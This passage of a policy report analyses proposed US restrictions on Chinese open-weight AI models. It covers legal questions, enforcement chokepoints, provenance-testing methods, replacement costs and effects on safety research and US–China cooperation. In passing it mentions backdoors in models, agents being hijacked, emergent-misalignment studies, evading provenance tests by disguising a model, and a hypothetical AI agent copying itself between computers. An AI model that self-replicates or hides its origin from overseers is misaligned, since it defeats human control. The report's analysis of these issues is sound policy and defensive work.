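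It is less certain that weights count as speech. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech partly because programmers use it to share ideas. Nobody reads weights that way, and although people read a model's answers, it's unclear whose speech those are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that a model's output is speech. Chan warns that an outright ban on models freely available online could conflict with the First Amendment, Outlook India reports.

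If weights are protected speech, whether a ban survives would depend largely on why the government imposed it. A ban aimed at hidden insecure code would face the more lenient test, under which it must serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The law in *TikTok v. Garland* passed that test. A ban aimed at a model's answers about Taiwan would almost certainly face a much stricter one. Officials who complain about propaganda therefore make a ban harder to defend. The State Department has said that Chinese models were designed to advance Beijing's narratives, and lawyers challenging a ban would surely quote that statement.

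### What the joint report recommends

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner House committee makes 12 recommendations, grouped under five aims: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these proposals would stop the furniture shop from using Qwen.

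This is more restrained than the report's warnings suggest, and easier to defend than a general ban. A bill of materials would help a company respond to a flaw found in any model, including an American one. It would work only if suppliers filled it in honestly, and a small firm might not know where its own supplier got a model.

Senator Tom Cotton similarly asked the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, arguing that audits give only "limited assurances" against backdoors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right about audits, though the same limit applies to audits of American models.

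### Testing every model instead

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, whatever country they come from. This would address the many weaknesses that don't depend on a developer's nationality. If agents built on DeepSeek were too easy to hijack, for instance, the company could fix the problem and retake the test, and an American model with the same flaw would be treated the same way. A country such as Kenya could use the same tests on Claude and Qwen without siding with the US or China.

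Testing can't rule out risks that depend on the developer's nationality, such as Beijing ordering a backdoor in a later release. The government would also have to decide what to do about a model that fails. It could forbid American cloud companies from hosting it, but anyone could already have downloaded a copy. Unless small developers were exempt, the cost of testing could fall hardest on the American open-weight companies that the House committees want to support.

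A combined approach could keep most of the benefit. Every model would face the same tests for ordinary commercial use, and rules about the supplier's country would apply only to sensitive work, such as controlling a power grid.

### Whether restriction protects American companies from competition

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and a free Chinese model that does nearly the same work could force them to lower their prices. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration with an idea for banning open-source models.

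That serious charge comes from a single unnamed source. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration, but that doesn't rule out that others at the company did. According to Uren, Dean Ball, another OpenAI executive, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance, which weakens one argument for restriction.

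A ban would hurt many companies. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July against broad restrictions, backed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir. Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that denying them foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence". According to a commentary for the Atlantic Council, their letter cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That figure counts use of American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones.

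These opponents have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that companies use to run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers for the same purpose. A partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI wrote the Atlantic Council commentary, which also opposes a ban. Both sides would make money from the policy they recommend, so their motives don't help much in deciding which side is right.

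Supporters of restriction reply that competition from China isn't fair. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that Beijing uses state money to kill competition, and that companies will ignore security to save on initial costs. The point about security is a good reason for regulation, because a company doesn't bear the harm its choices do to others. The point about state money is an argument about trade. If Chinese prices are artificially low, a tariff or a subsidy for American models addresses that directly, without anyone having to claim that Chinese models are used for spying.

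The Atlantic Council commentary suggests enforcing existing laws against false accounts and trade secret theft instead of banning models. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, but this power is unlikely to help because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that it covers physical goods, not files sent over the internet.

A ban's effect on competition would depend heavily on the alternatives. If good American open-weight models were available at a similar price, start-ups could switch to them and the closed laboratories would gain little. Axios found in July that powerful American alternatives were still limited. A House committee aide said, in comments relayed by Slashdot, that the committee was also investigating whether companies were being forced to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. This shortage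 is a reason to develop American alternatives before imposing any wide restriction.

### How China and Europe treat private use

China already keeps most foreign AI services from its public without a law that bans them by nationality. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so a foreign developer would usually have to register and make its model give answers Beijing approves. The regulator can have services from abroad blocked if they break the rules. Alibaba's chairman said in 2025 that Apple had chosen to work with Alibaba on AI features for iPhones sold in China.

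American companies are also part of the reason. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China, and in 2024 it began blocking developers there who had been getting around the restriction.

China's rules exempt organisations that use a model internally and don't offer it to the public, so a Chinese factory can generally run Meta's Llama on its own servers. An American ban on downloading Qwen would therefore restrict private companies more than China's rules on downloading Llama do.

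European rules mostly depend on what a model can do and where it is used. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models sold or published in Europe, wherever the developers are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test for serious risks and reduce them, even if the weights are open. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model, but this would not remove copies people already had. Data protection orders, such as those against DeepSeek, cover the transfer of personal data.

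Nationality matters more in Europe's rules for critical networks. Guidance agreed in 2020 lets governments judge a 5G supplier partly by whether another state could interfere with the supplier, and several countries have restricted Huawei on that basis. In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make such limits binding and extend them beyond telecoms to other critical industries. Officials could then keep suppliers from countries of concern out of important parts of a power company's systems without restricting a furniture shop's chatbot. If AI models came under these rules, Europe would have something close to the House committees' proposal for critical infrastructure. According to the Atlantic Council commentary, the Commission's recent cybersecurity plan also combines stronger model testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate.

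## Enforcing a restriction on weights that anyone can copy

A ban on downloaded weights would be harder to enforce than to pass. If Congress made it illegal for American businesses to run Qwen, the furniture shop's copy could still run on a server in its back room and answer customers without connecting to Alibaba. Officials would probably not learn of it unless an employee told them or somebody tested the shop's chatbot. Enforcement would depend mostly on the companies that distribute models, and on tests that can identify a model after someone has altered and renamed it.

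### Where a rule can take hold

Khawam's argument about chokepoints, where a few companies handle something that many people need, applies to keeping models out of a country as well as to export controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls, likewise says that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

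| Enforcement point | What a government could require | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Remove the developer's app | The developer's website, and apps already on phones |
| Model repositories such as Hugging Face | Take down the weights and any derivatives that name them | Foreign repositories, and derivatives with new names |
| Cloud companies | Stop offering the model | Customers who load their own copy onto a rented server |
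| Software vendors | Declare the base model and replace it if it is barred | Vendors who don't know or won't say |
| Large users such as banks | Keep a list of models in use and remove barred ones | Small businesses and individuals |

Cloud companies are probably the most useful place to enforce a restriction, because the largest models need a rack of specialised chips that few businesses own. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models reach American companies partly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A regulator can inspect those three companies far more easily than thousands of customers. But a customer can rent an empty server and upload the weights, and to stop that, the cloud company would have to search its customers' private files.

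A hosted model is easier to control because its provider can cut off access, which nobody can do once the weights are published. But the cutoff can affect more people than the restriction targets. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026 because, Khawam explains, it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

A restriction can do little about copies that people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall open weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove all the copies. A Chinese model would be even harder to contain if its developer wanted people to have it. An American order could make Hugging Face delete Qwen, but Qwen's developer,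 Alibaba, runs its own repository, ModelScope, in China.

Small models are the hardest to police because they fit on a cheap memory stick and run on a laptop. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that they also need no persistent connection to a provider. There may therefore be no network traffic to detect.

A government has a better chance of restricting future releases than weights that have already been copied. If repositories and cloud companies refused each new version, the copies already in use would slowly become outdated. The House committees also want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, IANS reports. That would affect a model before anyone could copy it, although Chinese laboratories could look for other suppliers.

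### What sellers declare and what files reveal

The simplest way to find out where a model came from is to ask the seller. Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's parent, but nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent.

Anysphere did not name Composer 2's base model when it launched in March 2026. TechCrunch reported at the time that an outside developer had found Kimi's name in an identifier that Cursor's software exposed. An employee then confirmed that the model started from an open base, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Using Kimi was legal, so Anysphere had little reason to hide it carefully. A company breaking a ban would presumably change the identifier, and investigators would then need a technical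 test to identify the base model.

A file's digital fingerprint identifies exact copies, but it won't match a fine-tuned model, because altering a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. The tokenizer, the file that lists and numbers a model's tokens, is a more durable identifier. The weights depend on that numbering, so makers of derivatives usually keep the original model's tokenizer.

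A matching tokenizer suggests that one model was derived from another but doesn't prove it, because a developer can reuse a published tokenizer for a model trained from scratch. A match may also suggest the wrong parent within a model family. In tests reported in *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), tokenizer and size together suggested that one of DeepSeek's derivatives came from a general-purpose Qwen model, when it actually came from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

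### Comparing the weights

An examiner who has both sets of weights can compare the numbers directly. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different numbers even if they are equally good at the same tasks. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. A common measure of the resemblance between weights a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

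Suppose a model had only two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changed them to 3.1 and 3.9. The cosine similarity between the two versions would be 24.9 / (5 × 4.982), or about 0.9996. A separately trained model with weights of 4 and −3 would score 0 against the original. Separately trained models this small could match by chance, but that is practically impossible for models with billions of weights.

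The modelDNA tool compares models by sampling weights from the same positions in each. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a French model, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir combined this score with three other comparisons and tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were well documented. It identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The benchmark is small, so a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 107 independent comparisons, and one that found only 80% of derivatives would have a similar chance of finding all 13. The tool also failed to match a model whose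 makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48.

Some methods can compare models of different sizes. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and checked whether it rose and fell in the same pattern through two models. In experiments on more than 110 pairs, this method could distinguish between unrelated models, different sizes from one series, and models built on a shared base. A ban on everything from Alibaba would need only a match to the Qwen series, but a ban on one release would require telling models built on that release from others in the series.

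A high similarity score may not settle a dispute over whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. A regulator would need its own laboratory, or a procedure that both sides had accepted in advance.

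### Recognising a model by its answers

Vendors often keep their weights private, so an agency checking whether a product derives from a restricted model has only the product's answers to examine. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only those answers. The test gives the product and its suspected parent the same short, random pieces of text and counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the product agrees with a set of control models. It reports a match only if the suspected parent agrees with the product significantly more often than any control does. In benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives.

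*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes how to use multiple-choice questions to test whether one model was derived from another. Shared unusual mistakes are stronger evidence of this than shared correct answers. The method therefore picks 40 questions on which the suspected parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model does not. In one demonstration, a derivative of a Qwen model matched its parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched it on 10.

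Zhang and colleagues then compared 770 pairs of models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19%, with the method from Nikolić and colleagues scoring highest. The older methods did poorly partly because many models are designed for input formatted as a chat, and that format changes the words they produce. When every model received plain text, the best older method identified about 82%. An agency testing a finished chatbot usually can't remove the vendor's formatting and instructions, so it should ask how well a test works with them in place.

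Models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same text. Wu and colleagues measured how far models' most likely next words overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their documented parents, and 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship. The first two averages came from only three pairs each, but a company that trained its own model on the same data as a barred developer could plausibly face a false accusation.

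### Why further training and distillation weaken the tests

These tests detect what a derivative has kept from its parent. Light fine-tuning leaves most of the weights and behavior intact, but long training on very different data leaves less to detect. Someone who knows how a test works can also try to disguise a model, and neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against deliberate disguise. The published detection rates therefore apply better to vendors who make little effort to hide a model's origin than to people determined to evade the restriction.

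Distillation causes a different problem, because the student model learns from its teacher's answers without copying its weights. A comparison of weights would trace DeepSeek's Llama derivatives to Meta but would not reveal DeepSeek's role as the teacher. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 0.987 between distilled models and their base models. If a government's definition of a derivative includes distilled models, its examiners need a test that can identify the teacher.

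One such test compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the suspect assigns much higher probability to R1's answers than the earlier version did, and the increase is smaller for other possible teachers' answers, R1 is the likely teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified the teacher almost perfectly this way when there was only one. The standard measures it tested were unreliable without the earlier version. A vendor may not have kept that version or may refuse to hand it over.

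Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, used only the models' current answers to trace which model another was distilled from. They replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compared the resulting sentence patterns. Their method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 later models built on two of DeepSeek's distilled models, although ten were trained further without any new R1 answers. But both of those distilled models were small and based on Qwen, and the method works only if the examiner includes the right teacher among the candidates. Jang and colleagues also caution that finding no match doesn't rule out the candidates.

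### Screening 200 products

Suppose an agency uses 200 AI products, 20 of which derive from a barred model. Its test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of other products. The test would catch 19 of the 20 derivatives. It would also flag about four of the other 180 products (2% of 180 is 3.6), so roughly one in six flagged products would be flagged wrongly.

The results depend heavily on which test the agency uses. The last two rows below apply detection rates from the Stemma benchmark:

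| Test | Derivatives found, of 20 | Derivatives missed | Clean products flagged, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 95% found, 2% false alarms | 19 | 1 | About 4 |
| Stemma: 87.8% found, 1% false alarms | About 18 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test: 19% found, 1% false alarms | About 4 | About 16 | About 2 |

False alarms become more likely when an agency checks for many barred models. If it compared each product with ten of them, and each comparison had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a clean product would have an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). The agency would wrongly flag about 33 products instead of four. Similar models would tend to set off the same false alarms, so the real number would probably be lower. The agency should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for the whole procedure, not for one comparison.

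Scanning a public repository would produce far more false accusations. Hugging Face holds nearly three million models, so a 2% false-alarm rate could produce more than 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues say Stemma's scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement. The agency could respond to an alarm by asking for training records or by having an outside laboratory compare the weights in confidence. A vendor whose product was not built on restricted weights could then show this without publishing its model.

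### What removal and replacement cost

The precedent is the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, for which the FCC put the approved costs at $4.98 billion in 2022. Workers had to replace radios and switches at thousands of sites while keeping the service running. The House committees warn that waiting to act on AI could lead to "another costly rip and replace effort".

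DoorDash estimates that it would need up to six months to replace one embedded model and almost no time to replace most others. This suggests that switching models is usually much easier. Engineers have to rewrite prompts, repeat any fine-tuning, and check that the new model doesn't make mistakes the old one avoided. But DoorDash is a large technology company, and a hospital whose software vendor has gone out of business might need longer.

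The replacement may also cost more to run. Late in 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 for a million tokens of output from V3.2, and OpenAI charged $10 for the same amount from GPT-5. A company that generated 10 billion output tokens a month would have paid DeepSeek $4,200 or OpenAI $100,000. Those list prices are now a year old, and the difference in actual bills could be smaller because some models use fewer tokens for the same job.

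But much of that difference came from comparing an open model with a closed one. Several cloud companies sold output from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B for less than a dollar per million tokens. Airbnb pays for the computers that run Qwen, not for Qwen itself, and an American open model of similar size and design would cost about as much to run. A ban would be most expensive for companies that couldn't find a good enough American open model and had to buy a closed one.

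### How good the substitutes are

The chairmen of the two House committees acknowledged in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and customisation. In November they said that American developers had not yet offered an open model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility all at once.

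A company that wants to keep its own copy of a model would have to replace Kimi with an American open model, which may be weaker. CAISI's estimate that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones doesn't rule this out, because the leading American models are closed.

The furniture shop would hardly notice losing Kimi, since a weaker model can also explain a late delivery. A company that looks for flaws in software might notice, because attackers could keep using Kimi. An overall score also hides differences between tasks, so an American open model could be better than Kimi at one job and much worse at another. Companies should test both models on their own work before a government assumes that one can replace the other.

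A closed American model would be more capable than either, but the shop's messages would go to another company, and the supplier could withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do in June. Once a ministry in Nairobi had the weights on its own servers, an American open model would protect it against a cut-off as well as Qwen would.

### What success would look like in numbers

A government should choose its measures before a ban starts, or it can point to whatever went well. For the agency with 200 products, reasonable targets might be:

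- **Coverage:** staff check all 200 products within three months.
- **Removal:** at least 18 of the 20 derivatives are gone within six months.
- **Errors:** the agency removes no more than one clean product.
- **Substitution:** fewer than 5% of the affected staff move to something riskier, such as a Chinese chatbot on a personal phone.

Counting products can mislead if some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 19 of the derivatives are payroll chatbots that could each cause a $200,000 loss, and the one the test misses controls a power grid and could cause a $500 million loss. Removing the chatbots would meet the removal target but eliminate less than 1% of the possible loss. The agency should check the most dangerous products first, and by more than one method.

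Past bans have worked best at reaching the agencies they apply to. Two months after the 2017 order against Kaspersky, a Homeland Security official told Congress that 96 of 102 federal agencies had reported back and that about 15% had found the software. But the order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which is where a model derived from restricted weights would be.

The Huawei and ZTE programme was slow because Congress first provided only $1.9 billion, enough to pay carriers about 40% of their approved costs. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after creating the programme. Replacing a model costs less, but a small town's water company might still need help paying for it.

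Bans on hosted services can work quickly when the service depends on one company and a large network of users. TikTok had roughly 200 million users in India when the government banned it in 2020, and it largely disappeared from the country. Many of those users moved to Instagram and YouTube, so the ban removed a Chinese supplier without ending demand for short videos.

Italy had less success when its data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. It found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block rose. Italians had to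 find a way to reach OpenAI's servers, but people who already had a model's weights could run it without connecting to its developer.

No government appears to have published how many copies of DeepSeek it removed under its ban, or what its staff used instead. Under the American order, agencies that want to keep a product have to ask CISA for an exception, so CISA could publish the number of products found, removed and exempted without naming any of them.

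## Effects on AI safety research and international cooperation

Some researchers run Chinese models to look for flaws in them. A ban could take the models away from these researchers, cut government testers off from Chinese developers, and make it harder for the United States and China to reach any agreement on AI.

### Researchers who study Chinese weights

Much safety research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model by reading its activations, switching parts of it off and retraining it. Through a hosted service, they can usually see only the model's answers.

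Safety researchers often use Chinese open-weight models. Most papers on language models that rely on a single open-weight family use a Chinese one, but nobody appears to have published a separate count for safety research. Individual studies show why researchers like Qwen. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model, whose weights other researchers could examine. A later team reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with only 500 million weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The Qwen2.5 family came in seven sizes, so researchers could check whether a finding held in larger models.

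Researchers could do much of this work with American models. Google publishes interpretability tools for its Gemma models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with their training data, which lets researchers trace a behaviour to the text that caused it. Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so Olmo is better for some questions.

Researchers can't find the flaws in Qwen or DeepSeek by testing a substitute model. CrowdStrike's tests for insecure code and Naseh and colleagues' work on censorship both depended on running Chinese weights directly. A ban without a research exemption would stop Americans from checking the claims that officials use to justify the ban.

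Studying only one family of models can also mislead researchers. In 2025 a team led by University of Washington researchers found that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random, whether or not its answers were right, raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points. The same training did little for Llama or Olmo, so anyone who tested the method only on Qwen would have greatly overestimated it. Safety researchers may therefore already rely on Qwen too much, but they still need it for comparison.

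### What research exemptions would allow

The main federal bills cover only government systems, so a university laboratory using its own computers and money would not need an exemption. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act includes exceptions for security researchers, law enforcement and national security work. The No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced, would let agency heads approve exceptions for research and testing, among other purposes.

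An exception for "security researchers" would clearly cover someone searching DeepSeek's weights for a backdoor. It might not cover a government scientist who uses a DeepSeek model to study how models learn to deceive people, since that research has nothing to do with where the model was made.

The federal contracting clause could also block some safety research. If Homeland Security hired a university to build a backdoor scanner, for example, the clause could stop the university from testing it on R1 unless the government waived the rule. A laboratory with an ordinary research grant would probably be unaffected, because the clause applies to procurement contracts.

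Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would do the most damage to research because, besides banning imports of Chinese AI technology, it would bar American companies from doing AI research with Chinese companies.

A research exemption from a wider ban would have to cover sharing models as well as using them. Safety researchers often deliberately train a model to misbehave and publish it so that others can test detection methods on it. If the model were built on Qwen, publishing it would mean distributing a derivative of a barred model. A sensible rule could let researchers share such models for research while forbidding their use in products.

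### Testers and developers

Once a Chinese model's weights are public, government testers at CAISI can download and test it without asking the developer. A ban on private use wouldn't change this, provided the government exempted its own testers.

Contact with a developer is still useful because it can let testers examine a model before release, as Zhipu's partners did with GLM-5.3, when the developer can still fix a flaw in every copy. Testers can also ask how the company trained the model and privately report flaws they find later.

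Placing an AI developer on the US Entity List complicates reporting security flaws to it privately. Suppose an American tester found a new way to hijack agents built on GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, which is on the list. If the details counted as unpublished technical information under the export rules, sending them to Zhipu could require a licence. Publishing them would avoid that problem but would also reveal the method to attackers.

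In May 2019 the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals and technical standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies remained unsure what they could say in standards meetings that Huawei attended. In June 2020 the department issued a rule allowing them to share certain technology there. The department could write a similar exception for safety reports before it lists another AI developer.

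*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, so a ban would directly affect only a minority. Universities commonly ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists. Listing more Chinese developers could therefore discourage joint papers that remain legal.

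### The diplomatic record

In 2025 a committee of several US departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, so the Commerce Department didn't list them, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

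That report appeared in June 2026, but the policy was older. The Commerce official in charge of export controls had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025, one source told Reuters, according to 齐 (2026) in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Chinese experts called the delay "a positive signal" in the state-run Global Times article *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). By delaying, the United States gave up tighter control over the chips and software those companies could buy, but listing them would have provided no real protection against their published weights.

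In late September, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens. The official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are short and don't define an incident. Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI", though they evidently mean the same thing.

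The DeepSeek order dates from before that summit but became public only in October. Beijing may not have known about it in September, so the agreement reached that month is little evidence of how Beijing reacts to such an order. The weeks between the order's publication and the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are a better test.

That summit went ahead even though, three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this.

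Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is easy to overstate. Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The leaders also disagreed about wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's dislike of regulation may have limited the talks more than Chinese anger about DeepSeek did.

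### China's response and its own restrictions

China protested the day after the DeepSeek order became public. The foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and promised to protect Chinese companies (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and asked the United States to revoke it.

The commerce ministry also threatened "all necessary measures", but only against action that "substantively harms" China's interests, and named no specific measure. In the same statement, published in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), it urged Washington to "make good use" of the new AI dialogue, which China could have suspended. China doesn't appear to have since announced a countermeasure aimed at this order.

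China couldn't easily respond by blocking American AI services, because it already keeps most of them from its public. It has targeted other American technology before. In 2023, after a security review, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even with American licences available, because China was trying to build its own. That looks more like industrial policy than a response to the DeepSeek order.

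China's proposed export controls on AI came out three days before the American order became public, so they weren't a response to it either. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Yet these controls could affect safety researchers more than the American order does. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that they could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above that size threshold.

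The proposal exempts technology that is already public, so researchers could keep studying Kimi K3. Its successor might need a licence before Moonshot could publish the weights, although the commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, AsiaOne reports. Small Qwen models are far below the size threshold, so most interpretability research could continue. The proposal would mainly hinder testers such as CAISI, which want to examine the most capable Chinese models.

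### What rivals can share

Cooperation on AI safety can be risky. Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. By these measures, they judge cooperation easier on verification (ways to check claims about a model or data centre) and shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, than on joint testing or shared research infrastructure.

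Two governments may need to reveal little to report AI incidents to each other. Suppose a Chinese bank finds an AI agent copying itself between computers and sending traffic to servers in Virginia. Beijing could give Washington the time, the addresses and a description of what the agent did without sending a model or saying how the bank's defences work. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious it must be to report.

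The risk of sharing evaluation methods depends on what they test. A shared test for false statements carries little risk, since each country can run it on its own models and compare results. A test of hacking ability is more sensitive because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and sharing their methods for doing so may help a rival's developers. For example, testers once learned that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then used the same technique to build better products.

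The table follows Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, with the access needed for each kind of work spelled out:

| What the two sides could share | Access to the other side's models? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and reports | No | Reports may reveal weaknesses in a country's own systems |
| Safety protocols and best practices | No | A government may push standards that favour its companies |
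| Tests for false or biased answers | No, if each side tests its own models | Low |
| Methods for testing hacking ability | No, if each side tests its own models | The methods may improve a rival's models |
| Joint testing of a model | Yes | Someone may steal or tamper with the model or test system |
| Checks on how much computing a developer used | No, but inspectors may need access to data centres | Inspectors may learn about chips and security |
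| Checks on which data trained a model | Usually access to the model or training records, though cryptographic proofs may reduce this | The records may reveal trade secrets |

A verification tool could also contain a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a related problem by allowing only certified cameras and sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance roughly how much the others would see.

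In May 2025 researchers from China, the United States and other countries agreed on a list of AI safety research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. It compares AI safety to aviation, where competing manufacturers share what they learn about accidents because a crash hurts them all.

Published weights make joint testing easier, though more so for American testers than for Chinese ones. American testers can already examine Qwen without negotiating access. Chinese testers can do the same with OpenAI's open-weight models but not with Claude or GPT-6, whose developers keep the weights private. If the United States barred its own testers from Chinese weights, it would give up access that it now has without negotiating.

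### Whether restriction and cooperation conflict

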